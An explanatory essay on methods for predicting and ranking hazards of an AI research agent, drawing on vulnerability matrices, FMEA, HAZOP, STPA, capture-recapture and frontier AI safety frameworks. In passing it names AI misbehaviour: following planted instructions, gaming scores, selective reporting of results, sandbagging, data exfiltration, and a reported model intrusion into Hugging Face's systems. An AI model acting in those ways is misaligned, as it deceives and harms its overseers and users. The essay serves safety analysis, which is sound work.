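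Both attacks Vanden Berghe and Riordan singled out became recognised problems. CWE has an entry for XPath injection. XML external entities, one of the two kinds of hostile inclusion they named, ranked fourth in the 2017 list of the ten most serious web application risks published by OWASP, a non-profit organisation. OWASP mentioned XML-based web services as particularly exposed. Its 2021 list included the problem in a broader category, security misconfiguration.

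This is weaker support for the method than it seems. Security researchers had publicly described both attacks before 2005, so the prediction was only that known attacks would spread with the technology. The paper also introduces XPath injection before any scoring, to illustrate the second assumption. An expert had noticed that XPath resembled SQL, and would have done so without the matrix.

The high scores for input validation are hard to get wrong, since nearly every program takes input. The prediction about buffer overflows would be a better test. Someone relying on Bugtraq frequencies would have expected many overflows in web services, but the matrix predicted them in the back-end systems.

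Later studies of web services don't show whether the 2005 scores were accurate. Karumanchi and Squicciarini, in *A Large Scale Study of Web Service Vulnerabilities*, examined more than 2,000 real services and found many of the least studied vulnerabilities, but they used a new taxonomy, so their results can't be compared directly with the 2005 scores. *Attack Taxonomy Methodology Applied to Web Services* (2024) lists 33 types of attack in five categories and still includes injection, but the list doesn't show how often each type occurs.

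With little effort, the laboratory could date its scores and lock them before anyone tests the prototype, then check whether the hazards with high scores turn up more often than the others. This would be a fairer test than scoring an old technology, because experts can't forget what went wrong with the old one.

### Where the arithmetic misleads

Vanden Berghe and Riordan acknowledge that equal weights are a strong simplification. They work worst when a hazard cannot occur without a certain property. If the laboratory cut the web-reading tool off from all outside text, the entry for that property would change from 1 to −1, and the score for planted instructions would fall from 2 to 0. That would equal the tool's score for gaming the score, even though an outsider would no longer have any text in which to plant instructions. Because adding scores cannot account for prerequisites, it is better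 to check those first and score only the hazards whose prerequisites are present.

Overlapping properties also distort the result. If somebody added "runs overnight" to the research agent's properties and scored it exactly like "unattended", the total for gaming the score would rise from 0 to 1 in the web-reading tool and from 2 to 3 in the experiment runner. The total for an operator's slip would fall from −1 to −2 in both, all without the laboratory learning anything new about the agent. Vanden Berghe and Riordan tried to avoid this by using their experience to choose properties with no causal connection, and conceded that this method was not statistically rigorous.

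The numbers also came from experience. With 54 vulnerabilities and 17 properties, there were 918 influences to judge. Many are easy, but experts will disagree about some, and a single disagreement can change the ranking. In the example, the influence of "unattended" on an operator's slip is −1, because people who aren't there can't type the wrong command. Another analyst might give +1, because a mistake in the settings on Friday would go unnoticed until Monday. The slip would then score 1 in both components and rank above gaming the score in the web-reading tool.

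Vanden Berghe and Riordan suggest using a finer scale and averaging the experts' answers. Here, −1 and +1 average to 0, which means "no influence", and neither analyst believes that. The analysts have different hazards in mind, a mistake during the run and a mistake before it, so the laboratory should give each hazard its own row.

The scores also leave out how bad the harm would be. A rare hazard that destroys two months of another team's work may deserve a test before a common one that wastes an hour.

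### Treating predictions as guesses to check

In the 1970s, penetration testers began predicting a system's flaws from those found in older systems, using the flaw hypothesis method. Clark Weissman developed the method at the System Development Corporation, and Richard Linde published an account in 1975. Weissman (1995), in *Handbook for the Computer Security Certification of Trusted Systems*, divides it into four stages, in which testers list suspected flaws, check whether each one exists, ask whether a confirmed flaw is a case of something more general, and recommend repairs.

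Weissman lists the ten most productive sources of suspicions about flaws, and the first is past experience with similar systems. The other nine mostly concern the system under test, such as unclear parts of its design, interfaces that nobody fully specified, and departures from the designers' assumptions. Testers rank each suspicion by how likely the flaw is to exist, how much damage it would allow, and how much work it would take to confirm. They check most suspicions by reading documents and code, since live tests are expensive.

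Hebbard, Grosso and colleagues give an example of the third stage in *A Penetration Analysis of the Michigan Terminal System*. They were graduate students with no formal training in breaking into systems, and the University of Michigan's computing centre had invited them to attack its operating system. A user's program could request a line from a file by giving the system a list of addresses where it should put the results, including the line's number and length. The system checked that every address lay in the user's own memory, then carried out the request.

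But the list was in the user's memory too. The students arranged for the system to write the line number over the address meant for the length. The system had checked that address before it was overwritten, so it wrote the length to a location the students had chosen in protected memory. This let them take control of the whole machine. RISOS had described the same gap between checking something and using it. After confirming the flaw in one routine, the students looked for it in others and found it in several.

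Most suspected flaws are never confirmed. Weissman estimates that four people working for six months on a system with fairly weak security will write down about 1,000 suspected flaws, assess the 400 with the highest priority and confirm 50 to 100. At least three quarters of the flaws they assess are therefore not confirmed. It is similarly normal for most of the hazards a laboratory predicts not to appear in tests.

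The matrix could supply the first suspected flaws in the research agent, but it has no stage in which testers use a confirmed flaw to look for others. If testers found that the experiment runner followed an instruction in the reading notes, they should check where else it follows instructions from, such as code comments or error messages, and add those cases to the list. UC Davis' *ECS 153A, Computer & Information Security & Privacy I* (2026) still teaches the method, including comparison with other systems' flaws.

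### Predicted flaws in Wi-Fi

A third group of predictions has been better followed up. *A Taxonomy of Computer Attacks with Applications to Wireless Networks* (Lough, 2001) reduced thirty years of attack lists and taxonomies to four conditions: improper validation, exposure, randomness and deallocation (failing to clear away data or access after use). Lough then looked for these conditions in IEEE 802.11, the Wi-Fi standard, and found many vulnerabilities. This approach does not use scores, and an analyst can check any design for the same four conditions.

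Lough did not test the predictions on real equipment. Bellardo and Savage (2003) tested two of them in *802.11 Denial-of-Service Attacks*, with very different results.

The first attack forges the message that a device sends to log off a network. Nothing in the message proves who sent it, so an attacker can disconnect somebody else. Bellardo and Savage tested this on a small network where four computers were transferring large files. When they attacked one computer for less than ten seconds, its transfer stopped at once and took more than a minute to regain its earlier speed. When they attacked all four, service practically stopped. Several hackers had independently built the same attack.

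The second concerned a field that a device uses to reserve the radio channel. Other devices must stay silent for the reserved time, up to about 32 milliseconds, so an attacker could block everyone by sending about 30 false reservations a second. Some experts who read early drafts of the paper thought the attack infeasible because the software built into Wi-Fi cards would not let anyone set the field. Bellardo and Savage got around that restriction, but the attack still failed because most of their devices violated the standard by ignoring the reservations. Some transmitted within about a millisecond. In a simulator that followed the standard, the attack completely blocked all 18 client devices.

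Lough's prediction was correct for the standard, but it failed on the devices because their manufacturers had made a mistake that happened to protect customers. Bellardo and Savage expected manufacturers to correct the mistake, since it also stopped useful features from working, and the correction would have exposed the flaw in the standard. Weber and colleagues wanted to keep track of masked flaws like this one.

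The laboratory should expect similar cases. A hazard predicted from the research agent's design may not appear in the prototype because of a bug, or because the current model is not yet good enough at the task. The laboratory should keep the entry and record that the test did not produce the hazard, and why, so that somebody repeats the test when the bug is fixed or the model changes.

Fixing a predicted flaw doesn't complete the list of hazards either. Eian's *Fragility of the Robust Security Network* reports that 802.11w, an amendment to the standard, removed the problem with forged log-off messages. The paper also describes a new vulnerability that the amendment doesn't remove, which lets an attacker disrupt a network about as efficiently as one of the old attacks did.

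### Hazards without a precedent

The most serious limit of all these methods is that they start from old flaws. A hazard that isn't in the rows of the matrix never gets a score, however many properties the analyst adds. For example, an analyst who started from a list of software vulnerabilities like Bugtraq's would not arrive at the research agent's selective summary as a hazard.

It would come from a list of problems in scientific research, where people have long known about selective reporting. Vanden Berghe and Riordan advise choosing vulnerabilities from systems with a similar architecture, which is sensible for web services but too narrow for an agent that does several people's jobs. The laboratory could choose a different comparison for each property:

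- For "unattended", scheduled jobs on shared computers, which fill disks and run up bills overnight.
- For "reads outside text", web browsers, which have to handle pages written by attackers.
- For "scored automatically", employees with numerical targets, who sometimes meet the target at the expense of the work.
- For "writes its own summary", researchers who report the experiments that worked.

A comparison with an old failure holds only if the new system has the property that made that failure possible, which is what Vanden Berghe and Riordan checked for XPath. SQL injection works because the database receives the programmer's command and the user's data as one piece of text. Language models mix instructions and data in the same way, so the comparison with planted instructions holds. The same remedy may not work, however, because SQL has prepared statements to keep the two apart and language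 models have no equally reliable method.

Some properties of the agent may have no good counterpart in older systems. Question marks in those columns are more honest than the zeros an analyst will be tempted to enter, because a zero means that the property has no influence, and nobody knows that. The laboratory can use the question marks to identify which properties to study directly, since the record of older systems is no help with them.

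The laboratory can also protect itself against some hazards that nobody has predicted. Bishop (1999), in *Vulnerabilities Analysis*, proposed breaking vulnerabilities into small "primitive conditions". If a vulnerability needs several conditions, removing any one of them prevents it, even if nobody knows it exists. For the research agent, withdrawing permission to delete other teams' files would prevent it from deleting them, even for reasons nobody has thought of. The same approach won't prevent the selective summary, because the agent needs only permission to write a summary.

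## Search the design for hazards, and estimate what the search missed

Engineers often have to judge a chemical plant or an aircraft before anyone has used it, so they go through the design piece by piece and ask how each piece could contribute to an accident. The laboratory can do the same with the research agent, and may find hazards that no older system had. It will then have to decide how far to trust the list. Experiments with hospital staff, students and car mechanics suggest that any one team will miss a lot, and that people rarely notice how much is missing from an incomplete list.

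### Failure modes and guide words

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) starts from the parts of a machine or the steps of a process. A team writes down how each one could fail, with the causes and effects. It then scores each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, probability and difficulty of detection, and multiplies the three scores to get a "risk priority number". The aerospace and car industries use FMEA widely, and hospitals have used it since the early 1990s, according to *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012).

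One step in the research agent's work is saving a trained model to the shared disk. The save could fail because the disk is full. The laboratory might score this failure 5 for severity, 6 for probability and 2 for detectability, since the agent would get an error message. The risk priority number would be 60.

Shebl and colleagues explain why the multiplication is unsound. The scores only rank failures, so a severity of 8 is worse than a severity of 4 but not necessarily twice as bad. A failure that scores 3 for severity, 8 for probability and 8 for detectability gets 192. So does one that scores 8 for severity, 3 for probability and 8 for detectability, though it would do much more damage. If the team raised both severities by one point, the milder failure's total would rise to 256 and the worse one's only to 216. A team can do the rest of an FMEA without multiplying the scores.

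Chemical engineers developed another method, the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), for plants full of pipes and tanks. The team states what a part of the design should do and combines that statement with a fixed set of guide words. For a pipe that should carry coolant, "no" prompts the team to think about a blockage, and "reverse" about coolant flowing the wrong way. The usual words are no, more, less, as well as, part of, reverse and other than, and teams often add early and late. The laboratory could apply some of them to the statement "the agent deletes files it no longer needs":

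- No: the agent deletes nothing, and the disk fills up.
- More: it deletes old results that a researcher needs to check the summary.
- As well as: it deletes another team's files along with its own.
- Part of: it deletes a model but leaves the record that lists the model as available.
- Early: it deletes files before the nightly backup has copied them.

Some words produce nothing useful for a given statement, and the team moves on. The hazard under "no" is easy to overlook without a prompt, because someone worried about deletion is unlikely to worry that it won't happen.

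### STPA on the research agent

FMEA and HAZOP teams mostly look at one part or step at a time, but some accidents happen while every part works as designed. For example, a permitted deletion could destroy another team's models. Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which Leveson and Thomas set out in a 2018 handbook, treats such accidents as failures of control, in which a person or program gives an unsafe command or fails to give a necessary one, often because of missing information.

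*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) works through the method in four stages. In the first, analysts list the losses, which are outcomes that stakeholders would find unacceptable. For the research agent, these could be another team losing its work, the laboratory spending more than it approved, and researchers relying on a wrong result. The analysts then list the hazards that could lead to each loss. STPA defines a hazard as a state of the system that will lead to a loss under worst-case conditions. The agent's ability to delete other teams' files therefore counts as a hazard even if the files are backed up nightly, because the backup could fail. Reversing each hazard gives the laboratory a rule, in this case that the agent must not be able to delete other teams' files.

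In the second stage, analysts map who controls what, and what information comes back. They usually draw a diagram, but a table is enough for a small system:

| Controller | Commands | Information that comes back |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher | Set the question and the spending limit; stop the run | The agent's summary and logs |
| Agent | Start and cancel experiments; write and delete files | Results, error messages, free disk space |
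| Cluster administrator | Set the account's permissions | Total disk use |

The last column has several gaps, any of which could cause harm even if no part breaks. The agent does not learn who owns a file. The administrator sees total disk use, which falls when the agent deletes something, so the loss of another team's models would look like routine cleanup. The researcher gets almost all their information from the agent, mostly after the run has ended.

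The third stage takes each command and considers four ways in which it could be unsafe:

| Command | Not given | Given | Wrong time or order | Wrong duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent deletes files | The disk fills up and everyone's experiments stop | The files belong to another team | The backup has not copied the files yet | The clean-up continues after there is enough space |
| Researcher stops the run | The agent keeps spending past the limit | The stop interrupts a save and ruins the only copy of a model | The stop comes on Monday, after a weekend of wasted spending | The pause lasts so long that reserved machines sit idle |

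Analysts do not ask at this stage whether a safeguard already exists, so masked hazards stay on the list.

In the fourth stage, analysts write loss scenarios, which explain why each unsafe command might happen. For example, the researcher might stop an expensive run too late because the spending figures arrive only once a day, because two researchers each think the other is watching, or because the researcher sees the overspending but lets the run continue to meet a deadline. More frequent figures would solve the first problem and a rota would solve the second, but neither would help with the third.

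### What STPA added to an AI safety case

When Mylius reviewed AI companies' safety frameworks, none of the companies had described a method as structured as this. Those that explained how they identify hazards mentioned workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts.

Mylius tried STPA on a language model that runs experiments inside an AI company and has access to confidential code, a system very similar to the research agent. Korbak and colleagues had already sketched a safety case for this system, meaning a structured argument that it is acceptably safe. Mylius chose one of 18 listed hazards, the agent sending confidential data outside the company, and traced four unsafe control actions to their possible causes.

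One of the four was a delay in shutting the agent down after staff had detected an attempt to send data out. Research deadlines competed with security, and the security staff lacked the authority to insist on a shutdown if research managers resisted. These causes had little to do with the model. Another was a failed command to clear the agent's memory, which nobody would notice because nothing reported whether the command had worked. A third was that the design relied on the judgement of the person who audits suspicious work, with no second check on it.

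Mylius argues that the safety case would give more assurance if it addressed causes like these. The organisational causes seem the most valuable to add, because a list of model capabilities or attacks could easily omit a manager who delays a shutdown.

The paper demonstrates STPA but doesn't test whether it finds more than other methods. Korbak and colleagues did not intend their sketch to be exhaustive, so it was bound to have gaps. Mylius chose the four cases to show a variety of causes and accepts that other systematic methods might have found them too. A fairer comparison would have had a second group spend the same time on the same system in an ordinary workshop.

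Mylius also cites Rismani and colleagues, who applied STPA to narrower AI systems in 2024, and Ayvali, who described in 2025 how to apply it to the wider process of developing AI. Two Google engineers spent five months part-time using STPA to study the reliability of a service. They found defects and, according to Google, finding them earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. That is a good result for so little work, although it is easier to judge what would have prevented an incident after it has happened.

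### Two hospital teams, one process

If a method finds hazards reliably, two competent teams that use it on the same system should produce similar lists. Shebl (2010), in *Promoting patient safety using Failure Mode and Effect Analysis (FMEA)*, tested this in two hospitals run by the same English health service trust. Two teams of seven each carried out an FMEA on the use of vancomycin and gentamicin, antibiotics whose blood levels staff have to monitor. Each team included at least one senior doctor, a pharmacist and a nurse, and met four times for 90 minutes each.

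The teams described the process in much the same way, one in eight main steps and the other in ten. Each team then listed 50 possible failures. Only 17 were on both lists, so together the teams found 83 different failures, and each found about a third of what the other did. Their top-five lists had no failures in common. They gave different risk priority numbers to all 17 shared failures. For giving the drug to the wrong patient, one team's number was 12 and the other's was 168.

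The members' jobs seem to explain some of the difference. The team that included a laboratory manager made laboratory analysis a separate step, while the team with four pharmacists included two pharmacy reviews. People presumably know most about what goes wrong in their own work. At the AI laboratory, a team of only machine-learning researchers would probably identify many hazards involving misleading results and far fewer involving disk quotas.

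The figure of 17 depends partly on judgement. The teams wrote at different levels of detail, so Shebl sometimes matched one entry with several. For example, one team listed the failure to find a doctor to write the prescription, and Shebl matched this with three entries on the other team's list, one for each basis on which the doctor might prescribe. A stricter reader would have found less overlap. The study compared only one pair of teams, so it can't show how much other pairs would differ.

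Shebl and colleagues then compared the two lists with the trust's own incident reports from January 2006 to January 2009. Of 22 relevant incidents, nine were of types that neither team had listed. Seven of the nine were omitted doses, the most commonly reported failure, which 14 health professionals had missed. One team's worksheet does mention "no dose given at all", but only as an effect of an unclear prescription.

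The guide word "no" and the "not given" column in STPA would both prompt a team to consider omitted doses. Nobody gave these teams such a prompt, so the study can't show whether it would have worked. But it takes almost no extra effort to ask, at every step of an FMEA, what happens if the step is omitted.

### Choosing a method

Direct comparisons of the methods show no clear winner. Sulaman and colleagues applied FMEA and STPA to the same forward-collision avoidance system for cars and got similar results. *The evaluation of methods for the prospective patient safety hazard analysis*, a thesis on oxygen therapy in hospital wards, used FMEA, HAZOP and fault trees (diagrams that trace a failure back to its possible causes). The analysis listed 186 hazards, and HAZOP covered the system less well than the other two methods. The systems in these two studies are very different, and neither is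 much like an AI agent.

There is better reason to think that combining several people's analyses helps. *Network hazard Analysis and Risk Management Systems risk assessment validation* compared analyses by individual participants with one by experts. The individual analyses matched the experts' poorly, but pooling them improved the match significantly.

This work takes time. *Is Risk Analysis Reliable?* (Westgard, 2012) quotes an estimate by Franklin, Shebl and Barber that a hospital FMEA takes 96 hours of staff time, based on averages of eight people and eight 90-minute meetings. *Testing Failure Mode and Effect Analysis* describes a six-month trial in children's hospital care in which staff proposed 19 topics and completed eight analyses. They dropped seven of the other topics because participants had no time.

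With only a few weeks, the laboratory might do best to use STPA for the commands that could do the most damage, such as deleting files and stopping a run, and to check everything else quickly with guide words. STPA suits the agent because many of the agent's hazards involve permitted actions and missing information. This reasoning is based on how STPA is designed, though, and the comparisons so far neither support nor contradict it.

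### What people miss when a branch is missing

After the search, the laboratory will probably show its list to experienced people and ask whether anything is missing. An experiment that Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein published in 1978 suggests this is a weak check. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) also describes the experiment.

They gave college students a fault tree showing why a car might fail to start. The full tree had six main branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine and mischief), and a seventh for all other problems. The students estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged to each branch. Some saw the full tree, while others saw a pruned tree with three of the six main branches missing. The instructions warned everyone that the named branches probably did not cover every possibility.

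Students who saw a pruned tree should have put all the missing causes under "other". If they had done so, its share would have equalled the total that the first group gave to "other" and to the three missing branches. It came nowhere near that:

| Who saw the pruned tree | Missing branches | Share given to "other" | Share it should have had |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 14.0% | 46.8% |
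| 26 students | Battery, fuel, engine | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| 16 mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 21.5% | 44.1% |

The students moved most of the missing share to the branches they could see. The battery's share rose from 26% on the full tree to 43% on the pruned tree that included it. In a second study, people who saw a pruned tree also thought a car was less likely to fail to start.

On the same pruned tree, the mechanics, who had about 15 years' experience on average, moved about two fifths of the missing share to "other", while the students moved about a sixth. Slovic and colleagues call the mechanics almost as insensitive as the students, which seems a little harsh. The groups of mechanics were small, but a later study, *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, also found that people who knew more about the subject were less biased, though they still did not adjust fully.

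*Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (Russo and Kolzow, 1994) tested three possible explanations for the bias. People may fail to think of causes that are not in front of them (availability), they may be unsure which branch a cause belongs to (ambiguity), or they may assume that whoever drew the tree included everything important (credibility). All three could easily affect a reviewer at the laboratory, particularly if the list came from a respected colleague.

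Nearly every taxonomy has an "other" category. Reviewers would estimate that little belongs in it even if half the taxonomy were missing, so a low estimate is poor evidence that the named categories are complete. If the laboratory divides its testing time by how important each category seems, "other" will get too little, so it would be safer to reserve a fixed share for unlisted hazards before anyone sees the categories. Reviewers should also write their own lists of hazards before they see the laboratory's.

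### Estimating what nobody found

Independent lists can also help estimate how many hazards the search missed. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, putting them back and catching a second sample. If half the fish in the second sample have marks, the first sample was probably about half of all the fish. Software researchers adopted this method, capture-recapture, in 1992 to estimate how many faults remain after people inspect a document or program, as *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* recounts.

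Suppose the laboratory sets up two teams that don't talk to each other. Team A finds 20 hazards, team B finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. Team A has found 10 of team B's 15, or two thirds. If team A is equally good at finding the hazards that team B missed, its 20 are two thirds of all the hazards, and there are 30 in total. In general, if the teams find *a* and *b* hazards with *m* in common, the estimate is

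*N* = *a* × *b* / *m* = 20 × 15 / 10 = 30.

The two lists together have 20 + 15 − 10 = 25 different hazards, so about five remain unfound.

The same calculation for the hospital teams gives 50 × 50 / 17, or about 147 possible failures. Together they had found 83, which leaves about 64 that neither team found. After four meetings and with 50 failures listed, each team might reasonably have thought it had nearly finished.

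The formula assumes that team B is equally likely to find a hazard whether or not team A found it. Real teams break this assumption because they have similar training and work in the same building. Suppose there are ten more hazards that neither team could have recognised, perhaps because nobody in either team knows how the cluster bills its users. The counts would still be 20, 15 and 10, and the estimate would still be 30, but the true total would be 40. The omitted doses were a blind spot of this kind, and the overlap between the hospital teams' findings did not reveal them.

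Even if every hazard is possible to find, the estimate can be too low, because obvious hazards increase the overlap between the lists and make both teams look more thorough than they are. Suppose there are 60 hazards, and six are so obvious that both teams are sure to list them. Each team has a one-in-three chance of finding each of the other 54. On average, each team will list 6 + 18 = 24 hazards, and the lists will share the six obvious ones and six others. The estimate is then 24 × 24 / 12 = 48. The teams have found 36 hazards between them, so they think 12 remain, but 24 do.

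The estimate can also be too high. If one team consists of security engineers and the other of researchers, they will look in different places and find few of the same hazards. Careless matching also has a large effect. If a stricter reader accepted only eight of the ten matches, the estimate would rise from 30 to between 37 and 38, and the estimated number of unfound hazards would roughly double. The teams should therefore agree on the unit, viewpoint and level of abstraction before they separate, and somebody from neither team should do the matching.

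Tests on software support this caution. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* found that no version of the method was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors, and that the estimates were substantially too low. *Evaluation of capture-recapture models* used requirements documents from a student project and found that the estimates were too low after one inspection and too high after a second. They were still useful for deciding whether to inspect again.

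The laboratory could get more than two lists with little extra work by having each member of both teams write one alone before the first meeting. *A Comprehensive Evaluation* (2001) recommends a model that allows some defects to be harder to find than others, together with a calculation called the jackknife. In its simplest form, the jackknife uses the number of hazards that appear on only one person's list. If four people find 25 hazards between them, and eight of these were each found by only one person, the estimate is 25 + 8 × 3/4 = 31. If many hazards had only one finder, a fifth person would probably have found more. This method reduces the problem of obvious hazards, but it can't reveal a blind spot that all four people share.

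An AI model could supply another list of hazards. Mylius suggests that language models could do part of an STPA, since the method breaks the work into small, well-defined tasks. But two copies of the same model would be a bad choice for the two teams, because they would tend to find and miss the same hazards, and the large overlap between their lists would make the search look nearly complete.

Someone from outside the laboratory, such as an administrator from another computing centre, would be a better addition. The laboratory can also check the search against the hazards it predicted from older systems, if neither team has seen them. If the teams' 25 hazards include only half of those predictions, the search may have found only about half of all the hazards, and the total would be nearer 50 than 30.

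## Decide what evidence a hazard needs to enter the list

The laboratory now has more candidate hazards than it can test in a few weeks. If the research agent had been running for a year, the laboratory could start with what had already gone wrong. Without incidents, the choice tends to fall to whoever is most senior or most worried. A manager might take deleting other teams' files off the list because it has never happened. A researcher who had read about AI models attempting blackmail might insist on adding it, even though the agent can't send messages to anyone.

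An admission rule is a written test that a hazard must pass to enter the taxonomy. The laboratory should write it before anyone discusses particular candidates, or people will shape it around the hazards they already want in or out. The rule should also reflect that omitting a real hazard can do more damage than including one that doesn't exist. Testing for a nonexistent hazard wastes a day or two and probably reveals the mistake, but nobody tests for or logs a hazard that isn't on the list, so the laboratory may not find out about it until the harm occurs.

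### OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains how the company chooses the capabilities it tests most closely before releasing a model, which it calls tracked categories. A capability qualifies if the risk it creates meets five criteria. The table applies these criteria to one hazard from the laboratory's list, the deletion of another team's files.

| Criterion | What OpenAI requires | Does file deletion meet it? |
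|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Somebody can identify a causal pathway from frontier AI to severe harm | There is a pathway to harm, but not to severe harm |
| Measurable | Tests of the capability can closely track the potential for harm | Yes: fill the disk on a copy of the cluster and see what the agent deletes |
| Severe | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage | No |
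| Net new | Nobody could cause the same outcome, at that scale or cost, with tools from about 2021 | No: a careless script could do it |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | People feel the harm at once, or no feasible measure can put it right | Yes: the models are gone at once |

OpenAI wrote these criteria to find the few capabilities that might justify holding back a release, so a laboratory that copied them for the research agent would have an almost empty list.

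None of the five criteria requires an incident, and OpenAI accepts that it may need safeguards against harms "that have never been realized." Plausibility requires only a pathway to harm, which is roughly what a hazard scenario provides. A determined writer can find a pathway to almost any harm, so most exclusions come from the other four criteria.

Measurability is the hardest criterion for a new capability to meet, because people usually develop good tests after the capability appears. OpenAI keeps a second list, of research categories, for capabilities that fail the criteria but could still contribute to severe harm. Some need more study before anyone can measure them rigorously, and others do no direct harm but could weaken the safeguards against something else. The list includes sandbagging, in which a model performs differently in a test than in real use. A model good at this would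 make the tests for all three tracked categories less reliable. Nuclear weapons are also on the second list, partly because nobody can fully study their development outside a classified setting. The laboratory should therefore admit a hazard even if no test for it exists yet, and then work on developing one.

Which hazards meet the severity criterion depends heavily on the threshold chosen. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and EU rules, covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident. A cyberattack that cost $20 billion and killed nobody would meet that threshold but not the other framework's.

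The "net new" criterion compares each model with the tools available at a fixed date. If OpenAI compared each model only with the previous year's tools, every model might add a little risk and none would ever count as creating a new one. The criterion also admits an old kind of harm if AI makes it much cheaper to cause, much larger, or possible for people who could not have managed it before.

The last criterion excludes slow harms that people could still repair. This may be one reason OpenAI removed persuasion, which it had tracked since 2023, from the framework in April 2025. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that the company no longer saw mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. OpenAI's explanation refers to its definition of severe harm but doesn't go through the criteria one by one. A gradual loss of trust in elections would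 probably fail at least two of them, since it is hard to link to thousands of deaths and is neither sudden nor clearly irreversible. OpenAI said it would instead handle persuasion through usage rules and investigations of misuse.

The commentary *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* objects that the framework covers only specific, named and measurable risks. The research categories partly address this, because a risk can be listed there before anyone can measure it. Neither they nor any other written criteria can help with a risk that nobody has named.

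These criteria may soon change. In August 2026, after an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was working on a new version of its safety rules. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on November 17, still assesses the same three tracked categories: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

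### Labels for the state of the evidence

Another approach is to admit hazards on weaker evidence and label them as such. Weidinger and colleagues did this in *Taxonomy of Risks posed by Language Models* (2022), which lists 21 risks in six areas. They called a risk "observed" if people had already seen it in language models, and "anticipated" if they had not but experience with other language technologies gave reason to expect it. Vanden Berghe and Riordan had reasoned about web services in much the same way.

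Observed and anticipated risks share one set of categories. When an anticipated risk is observed, its label changes but it stays in the same category, so older records still make sense. This is useful for a taxonomy that starts with almost no observations.

Two labels are too few for the research agent, though. "Observed" could mean that a tester once coaxed the behaviour out of a prototype or that three teams have lost their work, and the laboratory would respond very differently to each. A label also needs a date, because a risk that was only anticipated in 2022 may be routine by 2026.

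### A fixed core and a duty to look further

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, takes some of the choice away from companies. Its chapter on safety and security specifies four systemic risks that developers of the most capable models must assess if they sign up to it:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks;
- loss of control;
- cyber offence;
- harmful manipulation.

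Developers must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to public health, safety, fundamental rights and society as a whole. Under the Code, speed and difficulty of reversal can contribute to a risk being systemic, whereas OpenAI's criteria require one or the other.

This difference affected what OpenAI listed. The Preparedness Framework does not include persuasion, but the Frontier Governance Framework includes harmful manipulation because it is on the EU's list. The different admission rule let OpenAI list manipulation without needing new evidence about it.

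OpenAI lists manipulation as a risk but does not yet have a way to measure it. It sets out three capability tiers for each of the other three risks, but none for manipulation. It calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. That may well be right for influence operations, which depend on what many people do with a model over months.

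Developers may also treat the core as the whole list. OpenAI describes a broad process for identifying risks, with advice from academics, industry and governments, but its governance framework lists only the EU's four. Other companies may do the same, especially since METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, has published an example framework drawn mainly from the same chapter of the Code. A fixed core works best if developers also have to report where else they looked, even when they found nothing.

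The core list of hazards for the research agent could be very short. The head of the laboratory might decide that lost work, overspending and misleading results always get entries, regardless of the evidence, and ask each search team to submit at least a page on everything else.

### Test data and expert votes

OWASP's list of the ten most serious web application risks draws on far more data than any AI taxonomy, but OWASP doesn't rely on the data alone. For the 2021 edition, organisations contributed test results from more than 500,000 applications. OWASP chose eight of the ten categories from these results and the other two from a survey of people who work in application security.

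The survey was run because test data describe the past. A new kind of flaw shows up in the data only after somebody has noticed it, worked out how to test for it and automated the test, and testers have run the test on many applications. Practitioners may know about the flaw years earlier.

OWASP measured the share of applications that had a flaw at least once, not the total number of times the flaw occurred. An automated tool can report the same mistake thousands of times in one program, so a total would have favoured the flaws that tools are good at finding.

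Survey respondents ranked server-side request forgery first in 2021. In this attack, someone gets a server to fetch an address the attacker chooses. Testers had looked for it more than for most flaws and found it fairly rarely. Failures of logging and monitoring also entered the list through the survey. These may always be scarce in test data, because a tester attacking from outside can't easily tell whether anyone inside would have noticed.

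For the 2025 edition, OWASP had data on 2.8 million applications and kept the survey. Half of the respondents ranked software supply chain failures (problems that arrive with components written by somebody else) first, although the data contained few cases. Logging failures again entered the list through the survey. OWASP moved request forgery into a broader category, broken access control. Because the flaw is still on the list under another name, the move doesn't show whether the voters of 2021 were right about it.

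OWASP's lists for AI depend much more on opinion. When OWASP made its first list for language model applications in 2023, it had no test results from half a million applications to draw on. Nearly 500 people joined the project, wrote up 43 possible vulnerabilities, and reduced them to ten through several rounds of voting. More than 100 people contributed to the list for AI agents, published in December 2025, and by then they could also refer to some known exploits and incidents.

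So expert opinion filled two of the ten places on the web list and all ten on the first list for language models. Readers can't tell from an entry's rank whether the voters had met the problem at work or had all read the same article about it. The laboratory could help by asking voters to mark whether they have seen each hazard in real work, produced it in a test or only reasoned that it could happen. They should vote before seeing the list from testing, because the students and mechanics were so bad at judging what was missing from a fault tree.

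### Whether to act before there is evidence

All these rules allow the list to include some hazards that have not yet harmed anyone. Governments face the harder decision of whether to pass laws about such hazards.

*A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani et al., 2024) argues that the risks behind any "highly committal" policy should meet a high standard of evidence. It proposes four steps: a taxonomy of risks, research on how much AI adds to each one, a taxonomy of possible policies, and a plan that matches policies to conditions. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that nobody can meaningfully estimate the probability of disaster from very advanced AI, because there are no past data to calibrate a prediction. When California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an AI safety bill in 2024, he said that regulation must be based on empirical evidence.

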